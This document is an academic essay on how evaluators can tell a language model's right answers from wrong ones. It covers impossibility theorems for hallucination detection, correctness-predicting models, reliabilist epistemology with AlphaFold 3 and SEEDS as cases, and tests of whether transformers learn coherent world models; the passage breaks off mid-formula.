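Even when no fact changes, a model's size limits how well its confidence can separate facts from falsehoods. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study facts that follow no pattern, in a setting where plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. They prove that the more a model's confidence scores differ between facts and non-facts, the more memory it needs per fact. With limited memory, the best strategy gives some non-facts high confidence, even if the training data are perfect.

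A simple case is a memory that accepts every fact and a share ε of falsehoods. It needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, so with ten bits per fact it must accept about one falsehood in a thousand. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, it accepts about a thousand of them per fact. Its AUROC is still above 0.999, because it rarely accepts a randomly chosen falsehood. The accepted falsehoods have the same score as the facts, so no cut-off can remove them without also removing the facts.

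### The detection game

The argument about the prime minister does not apply to a detector that also receives information about the world. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked what such a detector could achieve given an endless supply of true statements.

They start from a list of candidate "languages", L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, which may be infinite. Each language is the set of statements that would be true in one possible world. An opponent secretly chooses three things: the language K that is actually true, the set G of statements the model can output, and the order in which the detector sees the statements in K. The opponent may repeat statements but must show each one eventually. At each step, the detector does the following:

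1. It receives one more true statement.
2. It asks finitely many questions about whether the model can output a given statement. It can also look up whether a statement belongs to a given candidate.
3. It gives a verdict, either "errs" (G contains something outside K) or "never errs" (everything in G is in K).

The detector succeeds if, after finitely many steps, its verdict is right and stays right. It doesn't have to identify when it has reached that point.

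The game is based on one that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967 to study how a learner could work out a language from examples. Gold's learner sees the same kind of stream but has to name K. If its guesses eventually settle on the right language, it has identified K "in the limit". Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed for every choice the opponent makes if and only if some learner can identify in the limit every candidate on the list.

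One half of the proof turns a learner into a detector. At step t, the detector checks the first t statements in a fixed list of all possible statements against the learner's current guess of the language. It answers "errs" if the model can output any of them that the guessed language excludes. Once the guess is right and the check has reached the model's first false statement, if there is one, the detector's answer stays correct.

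The other half turns a detector into a learner. The learner runs the detector on each candidate, treating it as the set of the model's outputs, and guesses the earliest candidate that contains every example so far and has the verdict "never errs". A candidate that lacks some true statement is ruled out when that statement appears. A candidate that contains all the true statements and some false ones eventually gets the verdict "errs". The true language passes both tests, so the learner settles on it.

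### A case where detection is impossible

Gold showed that no learner can identify certain collections of sets. One such collection contains the set of all positive integers and every set {1, …, n}. Each number k could stand for the statement "there are at least k stars". The true statements would then be 1 to n if there were exactly n stars, and all of them if there were infinitely many.

Suppose the model's outputs are all the positive integers. It never errs if there are infinitely many stars, and it errs otherwise. The opponent shows the number 1 and then alternates between two steps:

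1. Repeat the largest number shown so far until the verdict is "errs".
2. Show the next numbers in order, at least one of them, until the verdict is "never errs".

If step 1 never ends, the stream contains exactly the numbers from 1 to some m, which is a valid stream for a world with m stars. The model errs in that world, but the verdict stays at "never errs". If step 2 never ends, the stream contains every positive integer, so the model never errs, but the verdict stays at "errs". If both steps always end, the stream again contains every positive integer, but the detector keeps returning to the wrong verdict, "errs". So every detector fails for some world and some order of examples.

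Querying the model doesn't help the detector, because the model can output every number. The opponent can work out the whole stream in advance, without watching the detector, because a detector is a fixed procedure. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) makes the same point about Gold's proof, which defeats a learner by moving through a chain of ever larger languages.

Dana Angluin later showed that a learner can identify a collection exactly when every candidate in it has a finite set of telltale statements that are not all contained in any other candidate that is a proper subset of it. In this collection, the set of all positive integers has no telltales, because any finite sample with largest number n also fits inside the smaller candidate {1, …, n}.

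Other infinite collections do satisfy the condition. In one, each candidate is the set of multiples of some number. The greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals the number that generates K and stays there, so a learner can identify K and a detector can succeed. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly present this collection as an impossible case.

In this framework, generating true statements is easier than checking those of another source. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that for any countable list of infinite languages, an algorithm can eventually produce only new, true statements. Generation is easier because a generator can keep to statements that are true in many of the candidate languages, while a detector must judge everything the model might output.

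### Adding labelled errors

Karbasi and colleagues then change the detector's input to a stream of every possible statement, each correctly labeled as true or false. With these labels, detection is possible for every countable list of candidates.

In the proof, the detector's verdict is "never errs" until the stream contains a statement labelled false that the model can output, and "errs" from then on. If there are five stars, the stream eventually contains "there are at least six stars", labelled false. The model can output that statement, so the verdict changes to "errs". If the model never errs, no such statement appears and the verdict is correct from the start.

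Gold had proved a similar result for learners. As *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains, a learner with labelled examples can guess the first candidate that fits every label so far. Each candidate listed before K disagrees with K about some statement, and the label on that statement eventually eliminates it.

Shortening the list of candidates can make detection possible without labelled errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that a learner can identify every finite collection from correct examples alone. An astronomer who knew that there were at most 10²⁵ stars could therefore use that knowledge instead of labelled errors to build a successful detector. So Karbasi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that labelled errors are fundamentally necessary for detection.

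The theorem also assumes that every label is correct. If someone labels a true statement as false and the model can output it, the simple detector gives the verdict "errs" forever, even if the model never errs. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether another detector could handle such mistakes. They see their result as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but people's preferences indicate truth only to the extent that people prefer true answers.

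### How far the theorem reaches

The detector classifies the model as a whole, so it labels a model with one false output among billions "errs", just as it does a model that is always wrong. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) adds error rates to the same framework, but it studies how often a generator must err, not how to detect the errors.

The impossibility result doesn't apply to a single answer. A detector can treat the answer as false until it appears in the stream of true statements and as true afterwards, which is eventually right for any list of candidates. The same method works for any finite set of outputs, since the detector can wait until all of them have appeared. A real model with a limit on answer length has only finitely many possible outputs, so the result doesn't strictly apply to it either. This helps little in practice, because the detector would need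 a nearly complete record of the truth.

The game also has no time limit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan discuss a list of two candidates, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. If the model can output every string, a detector should output "errs" until it receives a string of odd length. Its verdict is eventually right whichever candidate is the true language, but the opponent can hold back the odd-length strings for a million steps. A result about the limit therefore doesn't establish how many examples an evaluator needs, or how high a detector's AUROC would be after a thousand examples.

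The model in the game receives no prompts, and an opponent chooses the order of the examples. Karbasi and colleagues say that their results carry over to randomly drawn examples and expect them to extend to prompts. The impossibility result concerns the worst case over all the worlds on the list, so an evaluator with good reason to think some of those worlds very unlikely may still do well in practice.

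### Consequences for the third premise

The third premise of the case for looking beyond outputs is that right and wrong answers differ in what the system represents. In the prime minister example, the two answers have the same hidden states and output statistics, so one is right and the other wrong because of facts outside the model.

A defender of the premise could reply that the model's representation of the prime minister became inaccurate on Monday evening, so the difference does involve what the system represents. But an evaluator cannot discover the inaccuracy by examining the model. They have to find out who is prime minister, and once they know, they can mark the answer wrong without any account of the representation.

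Access to hidden states would not have helped in the star example either, because the opponent can use the same model in every world. Under the theorems, adding labelled errors or narrowing the list of candidates makes detection possible. These correspond to two of the rival views, one that an evaluator lacks only labelled errors and the other that it lacks only knowledge of the subject.

The support for the first of these rivals is limited because the theorem's detector only looks up statements that someone has already labelled. A real evaluator has labels for only a tiny share of a model's possible answers. As with guarantees for individual answers, extending the labels to new answers requires an assumption about which answers are alike, and the theorem doesn't show that this assumption must draw on what the model represents.

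## Trusting a track record without looking inside

An evaluator can extend a track record to new answers by training a second model on answers already marked right or wrong. If the second model can identify the first model's errors, the evaluator doesn't need to look inside the first model.

### Correctness models

Xiao and colleagues call a system of this kind a correctness model. It takes a question and a response and estimates the probability that the response is right. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B to do this, using eight target models' past answers to MMLU exam questions. They used about 10,000 answers from each target for training and about 3,500 for testing. Another language model, which had the reference answers, marked each answer right or wrong.

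The correctness model reads the question, the target's full response and the target's name. A prompt then asks whether the response is correct, and the probability of "yes" is the score. The correctness model never receives the target's token probabilities or hidden states, so an outsider with one answer and a track record could use it. It still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the target's own P(True), as these AUROCs show:

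| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own P(True) | 0.807 | 0.707 |
| Predictor that learned from this target's history | 0.857 | 0.811 |
| Predictor that learned from all eight histories | 0.890 | 0.865 |

The general predictor was trained on eight times as many marked answers as each single-model predictor, so part of its lead may come from having more data. But it also did well on Phi-3-mini, a model whose answers were not in its training data. Its AUROC there was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers.

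Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the input to find out what the predictors use. A predictor given only the question can learn which questions a model tends to get wrong. Adding the letter of the chosen answer raised accuracy by 7 percentage points for the general predictor and 4 for the single-model ones, presumably because they could use their own knowledge of the subject to judge the answer. The answer's full wording helped further, since phrases such as "I believe" can be a sign of error. When the general predictor had only the question and the letter, removing the target's name lowered its accuracy by 2.6 points but its AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

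The general predictor therefore depends little on how any one model behaves. It combines labelled errors with knowledge of the subject. According to two of the rival views, these are what an evaluator lacks.

A large enough model can use a track record even without training. When Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the five most similar past questions, along with Gemma's graded answers, its AUROC for judging Gemma's new answers rose from 0.725 to 0.796. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit.

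### Do models know their own errors best?

P(True) and stated confidence both rely on a model's judgment of its own answers, which makes most sense if the model has information about its own correctness that others lack. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each to predict, from the question alone, whether it and the other model would answer correctly. They hid the responses because otherwise the model that knew more of the answers would have an advantage.

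| Predictor | Llama's answers: accuracy | Llama's answers: AUROC | Qwen's answers: accuracy | Qwen's answers: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 82.8% | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 83.1% | 0.763 |

Qwen predicted Llama's successes about as well as Llama did. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, because Llama gets 78.3% of the questions right and a predictor that always forecast success would be just as accurate. The more informative AUROCs show that both models had learned something about which questions Llama gets wrong, and that Llama was not clearly better at predicting this.

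The same figures are consistent with a little self-knowledge. Llama trails Qwen by 0.006 on Llama's answers and by 0.031 on Qwen's, a difference of 0.025, so each model does slightly better on its own answers than its general ability would suggest. Two pairs of smaller models show the same pattern, with differences of 0.010 and 0.018. Differences this small could be due to chance in a test of 3,500 questions.

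Any such advantage disappeared once the predictors could read the response. Qwen then judged Llama's answers with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama when judging its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge. In a further test without training, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models, but it judged its own answers less well (0.794) than those of the other four (0.819 to 0.844). Perhaps the same false association that leads a model to a wrong answer also leads it to approve that answer.

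These tests measure what a model can report about its own correctness after training or in reply to a prompt, so its hidden states may still contain more while it is answering. The tests count against the third premise, that separating right from wrong answers requires some notion of what the system represents. The correctness model separates Llama's answers fairly well with no information about Llama's internal states. The correctness model may itself represent facts about the subject, but the premise concerns the system under evaluation, and a teacher with an answer key could also separate the answers without knowing what that system represents.

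### Justification by a reliable process

Process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman proposed in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), implies that a good enough process is all a user needs. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) restates the theory as a rule that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones, so it can make occasional errors, but one lucky success isn't enough.

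Goldman illustrates the value of reliability with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another one tomorrow. A good cup from an unreliable machine tastes just as good, but it gives less reason to expect a second.

The rule doesn't require the person to understand the process. People relied on their eyes long before anyone knew how the retina works, and it would be odd to say that none of their beliefs about what they saw were justified. Durán and Formanek apply this reasoning to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the elements relevant to its justification. If justification depends on reliability, an opaque process can still justify a belief.

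Accepting every answer a language model gives is one process, and its reliability is the model's overall accuracy. Accepting only the answers that the correctness model scores above 0.9 is another process, and usually a more reliable one. A reliabilist can therefore use any score that separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the score is based on.

### Which process?

In 1998, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued that this theory faces the generality problem. The series of events that produces a belief belongs to many types of process at once. Someone who accepts Llama's answer to a trivia question is trusting a language model, trusting Llama, trusting Llama on trivia, and trusting an answer with a score above 0.9. These types have different success rates, and the theory needs to specify which rate determines whether the belief is justified. This is the reference-class problem applied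 to justification instead of probability.

Xiao and colleagues tested their general correctness predictor, trained only on exam questions, on trivia questions. It ranked the answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia, with AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.895. But its expected calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia predictor. Its scores were off by about ten percentage points on average, so trivia answers with a score of 0.9 differ in reliability from answers in general with that score.

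Recalibrating on 5% of the trivia data, roughly 700 marked answers, reduced the error to 0.031. The researchers could do this because they knew the kind of question had changed and they had marked answers to the new kind. They could not have learned from the exam record alone that trivia would need separate treatment.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket that reused motion-tracking software from Ariane 4, where it had worked. The software converted the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit number, which could be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5's flight produced a larger value, the conversion failed, and the rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Every Ariane 4 flight had counted as a success for the process "run this software", but none had tested that process at Ariane 5's speeds.

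An engineer could have predicted the Ariane 5 failure by looking inside the software, seeing what the 16-bit number stood for and knowing how fast the new rocket would fly. This internal knowledge was useful because the conditions had changed, but a simulated flight at Ariane 5's speeds could also have revealed the fault without anyone reading the code. The same risk exists for language models, because two models with equal scores on past questions can be organised differently inside and behave differently on new ones.

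### Evidence that a process is reliable

Durán and Formanek developed a version of Goldman's theory for computers, called computational reliabilism. It identifies four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares the results with the real world.
2. Robustness analysis, which examines whether differently built models give the same result. For example, Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that modelled individual people and one that modelled travel between populations.
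3. A history of successful and unsuccessful use.
4. Expert knowledge.

A track record is thus only one of four sources, and Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as stronger than expertise, which can be idiosyncratic. This ranking is less helpful for language models because verification means comparing a program with a mathematical model of its subject, such as the equations for airflow. Nobody has written equations for birthplaces or exam answers, so an evaluator can't check whether a network implements them. The evaluator can still validate the network, largely by marking its answers.

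Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek expect scientists to have reasons for trusting their methods. They argue that his theory can't explain why researchers put so much effort into checking simulations. On their view, a belief can be justified because a reliable simulation produced it, but a researcher who claims a checking method is reliable must give reasons. Those reasons depend on other methods that must also be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of methods ends.

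Durán later sorted such evidence into three types of "reliability indicator": technical performance, sound use of scientific concepts, and scrutiny by scientists and the public. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), he calls an algorithm reliable if it gives true outputs most of the time and people have built and maintained it using a variety of these indicators. He describes the indicators as external to the algorithm, but this is a loose use of "external" because checking whether code is correct can involve reading it.

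Durán uses Wu and Zhang's face-recognition study to show why he doesn't rely on accuracy alone. Wu and Zhang trained a network to identify criminals from photographs of their faces and reported an accuracy of about 95%. Durán objects that the accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test photographs, without any theory of crime. Even if 95% is a good record whatever produced it, as a strict reliabilist could argue, it covers only photographs from the same collection. If the photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different sources, for example, the network might have learned to recognise the source. An evaluator who knew something about crime or photography would have had reason to test the network on other pictures.

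Humphreys also objects that a few serious errors can undermine trust in an algorithm even if they barely affect its success rate. A system that matches faces to suspects might be right thousands of times and then misidentify an innocent person, who goes to prison. Durán replies that a serious error may be a random fault in an otherwise reliable system, and proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same error returns, it is probably systematic. It may then be appropriate to suspend trust only where conditions differ from those of the tests, for example when people wear masks.

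Rerunning the algorithm works as a test only after someone has recognised the error, so it would not find a language model's self-consistent errors.

### Knowing why a model fails

Ramón Alvarado (2020) thinks that reliabilists require too little for trust. *Machine guessing, pigeon superstition and trust in AI* compares image-recognition systems with pigeons, which can also learn to identify patterns. Both can be useful in practice, but he argues that predictive success is not enough to justify trusting them in science, medicine or policy. Machine-learning systems are opaque and prone to failure in ways that other methods are not.

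According to Rathkopf, *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) adds the objection that using a model rigorously requires knowing how and why it fails. Deep networks generally don't allow this, because an error can't be traced to a particular step of the computation. On this view, computational reliabilists must either use information from inside the model, and so face the opacity they hoped to avoid, or accept that their assessments are not good enough for rigorous science.

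The objection is right that the cause of a model's errors is more informative than a list of them, but knowing when a model fails doesn't always require knowing which internal step went wrong. Suppose a model gets ten people's birthplaces wrong because it confuses them with the cities where those people later became famous. An evaluator who knows this can predict the eleventh error. The evaluator could form that hypothesis by comparing the ten wrong answers with the ten biographies, then test it on further answers.

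Rathkopf makes a similar point in reply, arguing that the dilemma assumes reliability must belong to the model, when it can belong to the whole workflow around it. Researchers need to know enough about the subject and the conditions in which errors occur to remove doubtful outputs or warn users about them. The model can keep making errors that nobody can trace. Rathkopf also doesn't require users to know that the workflow is reliable, which brings him closer to Goldman than to Durán and Formanek. He thinks knowledge of reliability matters because it helps researchers build and improve the workflow.

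### AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a definite three-dimensional shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 uses a diffusion model to predict these shapes and how proteins fit together with other molecules. Some stretches of protein, called intrinsically disordered regions, have no stable shape and shift between many loose ones. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a compact structure there, which Rathkopf counts as a hallucination because it misrepresents the protein.

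The developers first tried to prevent these errors. They added training examples from an earlier model, AlphaFold-Multimer, which draws unstructured regions as extended loops. This greatly reduced the invented structures but did not eliminate them, so the workflow also has to catch errors after they occur:

1. The diffusion component generates many candidate structures for the same protein.
2. A confidence head, a part of the network with a different training task, estimates the error in each candidate. It learned to do this from the differences between generated structures and structures that scientists had determined by experiment.
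3. A ranking score combines these estimates with rules from chemistry. It penalises candidates in which atoms of different chains overlap heavily, and it favours candidates that leave more of the protein exposed to the surrounding liquid, as disordered regions usually are.
4. The user receives the highest-ranking candidate, along with a confidence score for the neighbourhood of each atom. This score is called pLDDT, and a low value warns that the structure there may be wrong or the region disordered.

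A biologist can therefore use one part of a predicted structure and ignore another. Rathkopf notes that the developers checked both kinds of score on proteins outside the training data. When they generated more candidates, the top-ranked structures were more accurate, and low pLDDT values marked disordered regions.

AlphaFold 3 catches errors without tracing their causes, but its confidence head is part of the network, so it is less external than a correctness model and resembles a probe more than an output statistic. Like a probe, the head needs labels, which come from decades of laboratory measurements. Its developers could use it without first working out what the network's internal states represent.

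The exposure rule depends on knowledge of the subject in a different way. It works because biochemists already knew that disordered regions are usually loose and exposed. Without that knowledge, a reader couldn't tell from the drawing alone that a compact version of such a region was wrong, because it can look entirely plausible.

### SEEDS

Small errors in today's weather measurements grow into large differences in the forecast within days. Forecasters therefore run many forecasts, called an ensemble, from slightly different starting points and count how many predict rain. Each run solves the equations of physics for the whole planet, which takes a great deal of computing. Estimating the chance of a rare event such as a cyclone requires an especially large ensemble.

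SEEDS reduces the computation needed by starting with a few conventional forecasts and using a diffusion model to generate many more. A typical ensemble has 512 members, each a complete map of the world's weather on a given date. Each map represents one way the weather might turn out, so it can differ from what happens without being wrong, but it is wrong if it shows something physically impossible. For example, the height at which the air reaches a certain pressure depends on the temperature of the air below, and a generated map could combine a temperature and a height that cannot occur together. The developers checked some maps for such conflicts but acknowledge that they can't rule them out.

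Rathkopf argues that the forecast can still be reliable if the faulty maps are not too common and don't all err in the same direction. One faulty map out of 512 changes the predicted chance of rain by at most 0.2 percentage points. Faulty maps matter more for rare events. If the chance of a cyclone is 1%, only about five maps should show one, so five more maps with false cyclones would double the predicted chance. Forecasting rare events is also one of the main reasons to use large ensembles.

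Even if none of the maps is faulty, 30 rainy maps out of 100 don't establish a 30% chance of rain, because the model that generates them may produce rain too often. The developers of SEEDS corrected for such biases and compared the resulting probabilities with held-out weather data. They used the Brier score for events that either happen or don't, and a related measure for quantities such as temperature.

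A model's good results on past weather support trust in its future forecasts only if future conditions are similar in the ways that affect its performance. Rathkopf emphasises that judging this similarity takes knowledge of the atmosphere. He uses this point to distinguish his view from what Eamon Duede calls "brute inductivism", the practice of inferring reliability from past success alone.

The two workflows use all three resources that bear on the dispute over what an evaluator needs:

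| Resource | AlphaFold 3 | SEEDS |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the outputs | Little role | The share of maps that show an event |
| Labels | Experimental structures, which train and test the confidence scores | Past weather, which corrects and tests the probabilities |
| Knowledge of the target | Rules about overlapping atoms and exposed regions | Physics in the starting forecasts, and judgments about which conditions are alike |

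Only AlphaFold 3 separates better outputs from worse ones. SEEDS makes the forecast as a whole reliable but does not identify which maps are faulty, so its approach would not help a user tell whether a particular answer from a language model is correct.

### Where knowledge runs out

Rathkopf considers the objection that experiments, not workflows, justify trust in these systems. Duede sees AI as a tool for discovery, which suggests hypotheses for scientists to test. Biologists can measure a predicted structure, and anyone can check a rain forecast by waiting. Rathkopf replies that discovery and justification are hard to separate, because scientists already use judgments of reliability when they decide which predictions to pursue. Waiting also has a practical problem, since a storm warning is useless if people can trust it only after the storm has passed.

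His own account applies only where science is mature, meaning that researchers have established knowledge of the target. The two cases suggest that mature science provides trustworthy labels, because researchers can measure a protein or record the temperature. It also seems to provide grounds for treating new cases like old ones. Plentiful labels can make up for some lack of theory, as when 700 marked trivia answers repaired the correctness model's calibration, but only if someone can mark the answers.

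Chatbot users ask about subjects that differ widely in how easily answers can be checked. An evaluator could build a workflow that checks code by running it, or citations by having a librarian confirm that the articles exist. For an open research question, there may be no graded answers and no agreed rules for spotting a bad one. Even if the evaluator has a long record of the model's success on exam questions, that record does not show whether the research question is similar to them in the ways that matter.

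## Systems that give the same answers for different reasons

If two systems with the same track record can differ on the next question because they work differently inside, an evaluator could learn something by examining a system's internals that its track record doesn't show. This argument for looking inside holds whether or not any particular output statistic fails.

### Block's conversation machine

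The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. His target was a refined version of the Turing test, on which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. He described a machine with that capacity:

1. Consider every series of sentences that a person could type within an hour. English has finitely many words, so the number of such series is enormous but finite.
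2. A team of programmers keeps only the series that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly.
3. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B.
4. When the person replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types out the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way for the rest of the hour.

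This machine can discuss anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of all its replies. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but his games aren't evidence that he is intelligent.

Block claims only that some ways of producing sensible replies, such as looking them up, are not intelligent. He doesn't conclude that intelligence requires a mind organised like a human one. He imagines Martians who behave as people do but process information very differently, and he counts them as intelligent.

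Even if Block is right about intelligence, his machine doesn't show that an evaluator has to look inside a system to judge its reliability. A system's accuracy on a set of questions depends only on its answers, so two systems that give the same answer to every possible input are equally reliable, whatever happens inside them. The machine's sensible replies need not be true, but suppose the programmers had stored only true answers to factual questions. As long as the facts didn't change, the machine would never be wrong, and someone who wanted to know where Obama was born would have no reason to prefer an intelligent system that sometimes errs.

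### Incomplete tests

A model's internal organisation is relevant to its reliability because no evaluator can test every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts.

Suppose one program stores the 144 products from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and another does long multiplication. Both answer all 144 questions correctly, but someone who has read the programs can tell, before testing them, that only the second can answer 13 × 7.

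This problem is older than today's language models. Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that many different models can predict the same data about equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues used the term "underspecification" for training procedures that can produce many models with equally good test scores. They warned that such models can behave very differently in use.

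### Taxi routes without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for such hidden differences in transformers that predict routes through Manhattan. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions on a street map with 4,580 intersections. They trained one model on shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to simulate traffic, and a third on random walks.

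All three models seemed to have learned the map. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 97% of the first model's routes between new pairs of intersections were the shortest possible. A linear probe on the hidden states identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time.

Legal moves can be weak evidence that a program is tracking the board. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will almost always make a legal move, because the columns are rarely full.

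Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which they call compression. Two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination can be continued in the same ways, so the test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. They also tested the models on detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that left the destination reachable.

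| Training routes | Probe identifies the intersection | Compression test passed | Valid routes without detours | Valid with detours at 1% of steps | Valid at 10% | Valid at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with altered street lengths | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The drop from 99% to 69% is large for a detour rate of 1%, but the shortest training routes average about 38 turns, so roughly a third of routes would include at least one detour. If every detour had ruined its route, about 68% of routes would have remained valid. That is close to the observed 69%, so a single detour was apparently enough to make the model fail in nearly every case.

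Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were not just random errors in following an accurate map.

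They attribute the failures under detours to incoherent maps like this one. The ranking of the models fits that explanation, since the model that did best on compression also handled detours best. But the random-walk model lost no accuracy when one step in ten was a detour, even though it failed half of the compression tests and implied a bizarre map.

A simpler explanation is the difference in training data. Shortest routes never include a wrong turn, so a detour put the first two models in situations unlike anything in their training. The other model was trained on random walks, which often stray from the direct route. Someone who knew how the researchers had made the three training sets could have guessed which model would cope with detours, without access to the models.

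The evidence from inside the models was the least informative, because the probe scored above 90% for all three, including the two that collapsed. The tests that exposed the weakness used only sequences of turns, the models' probabilities for them, and a correct street map to check them against.

The same pattern appeared in general-purpose language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed all the seats, but it passed the compression test only 21% of the time. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were allowed.

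### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts the positions of planets has learned the law of gravity. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very well by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, and his laws also apply to problems unrelated to orbits.

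The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to output the force on each planet. A model that already used forces to predict orbits should have learned this from a small amount of data, but the transformer's force predictions were poor.

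Next they used software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between the bodies. For five collections of solar systems, the software found five different formulas for the model's predicted forces, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

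An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such models instead learn the distinctions that their original training rewards. Vafa and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one.

These are also tests of behaviour, though they require training the model further. Vafa and colleagues chose not to rely on probes because a probe may find several quantities in the hidden states without showing which of them the model uses. The model failed at predicting forces, which it had never had to do before. Someone who only needs a planet's position next week can still rely on the model for solar systems like the simulated ones.

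In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the orbit model to find out why it had failed. Each axis is divided into 7,000 bins, and the model receives a position as the lists of numbers assigned to its bins. These lists are random at first, so neighbouring points start out unrelated and training has to bring them together, which it did only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained lists with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

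Liu and colleagues argue that a model with such a poor map of space cannot compute gravity, because gravity depends on distance. The argument isn't conclusive, because the model might store positions in a form that a linear probe misses. It predicts the next position so accurately that it must keep a good deal of information about position somewhere.

The diagnosis led to changes that worked. When the researchers used ordinary coordinates and added noise to the training examples, the transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it computed forces. Both models can continue an orbit, but their predictions should differ if a passing object knocks a planet onto a new path, because a model that fits an ellipse to the whole history would still be using points from the old orbit. An evaluator who knew which method a model used would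 know to test that case.

### Two networks, one picture

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that give the same output for every input. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns a colour, so running it on all the points draws a picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search that evolves small networks without aiming at a fixed picture. The researchers trained a second network in the usual way to draw the same skull.

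Each neuron also has a value at every point, so its activity can be displayed as a picture too. The evolved network came close to using one mechanism for each feature and keeping independent features separate. The trained network split the mechanism for a single feature into pieces and mixed them with the mechanisms for other features. Kumar and colleagues compare this to software full of copied and pasted code. When they varied individual weights, the evolved network was much better at changing one meaningful aspect of the picture at a time.

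The two networks draw the skull equally well, just as Block's machine would be as reliable as any speaker whose answers it matched. The networks differ when someone alters them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as a gap between observation and intervention, because two representations can match in everything an observer sees and differ once someone changes part of the system.

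This is a good reason for developers who plan to train a network further to care about its internal structure. Kumar and colleagues also suspect that disorganised structure makes large models unreliable on subjects with little training data. We can't use the skull networks to test this, because they give the same answer on every possible input.

### Stable states and rephrased questions

In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed that an individual correct answer from a language model is more likely to stay correct when the question is reworded if the hidden state behind it stays much the same. They tested this on 4,411 facts and mathematics problems, presented in original and altered forms for a total of 76,766 queries. The alterations change the wording, format, surrounding context or language.

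The researchers recorded the hidden state just before each model began its answer, in the last quarter of its layers. A change of language or format moves the states of all the items in similar ways, so they estimated this shared movement from other items and removed it. They divided the remaining movement by the typical distance between two different items of the same type. If D is the result, averaged over layers, the item's stability is

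$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

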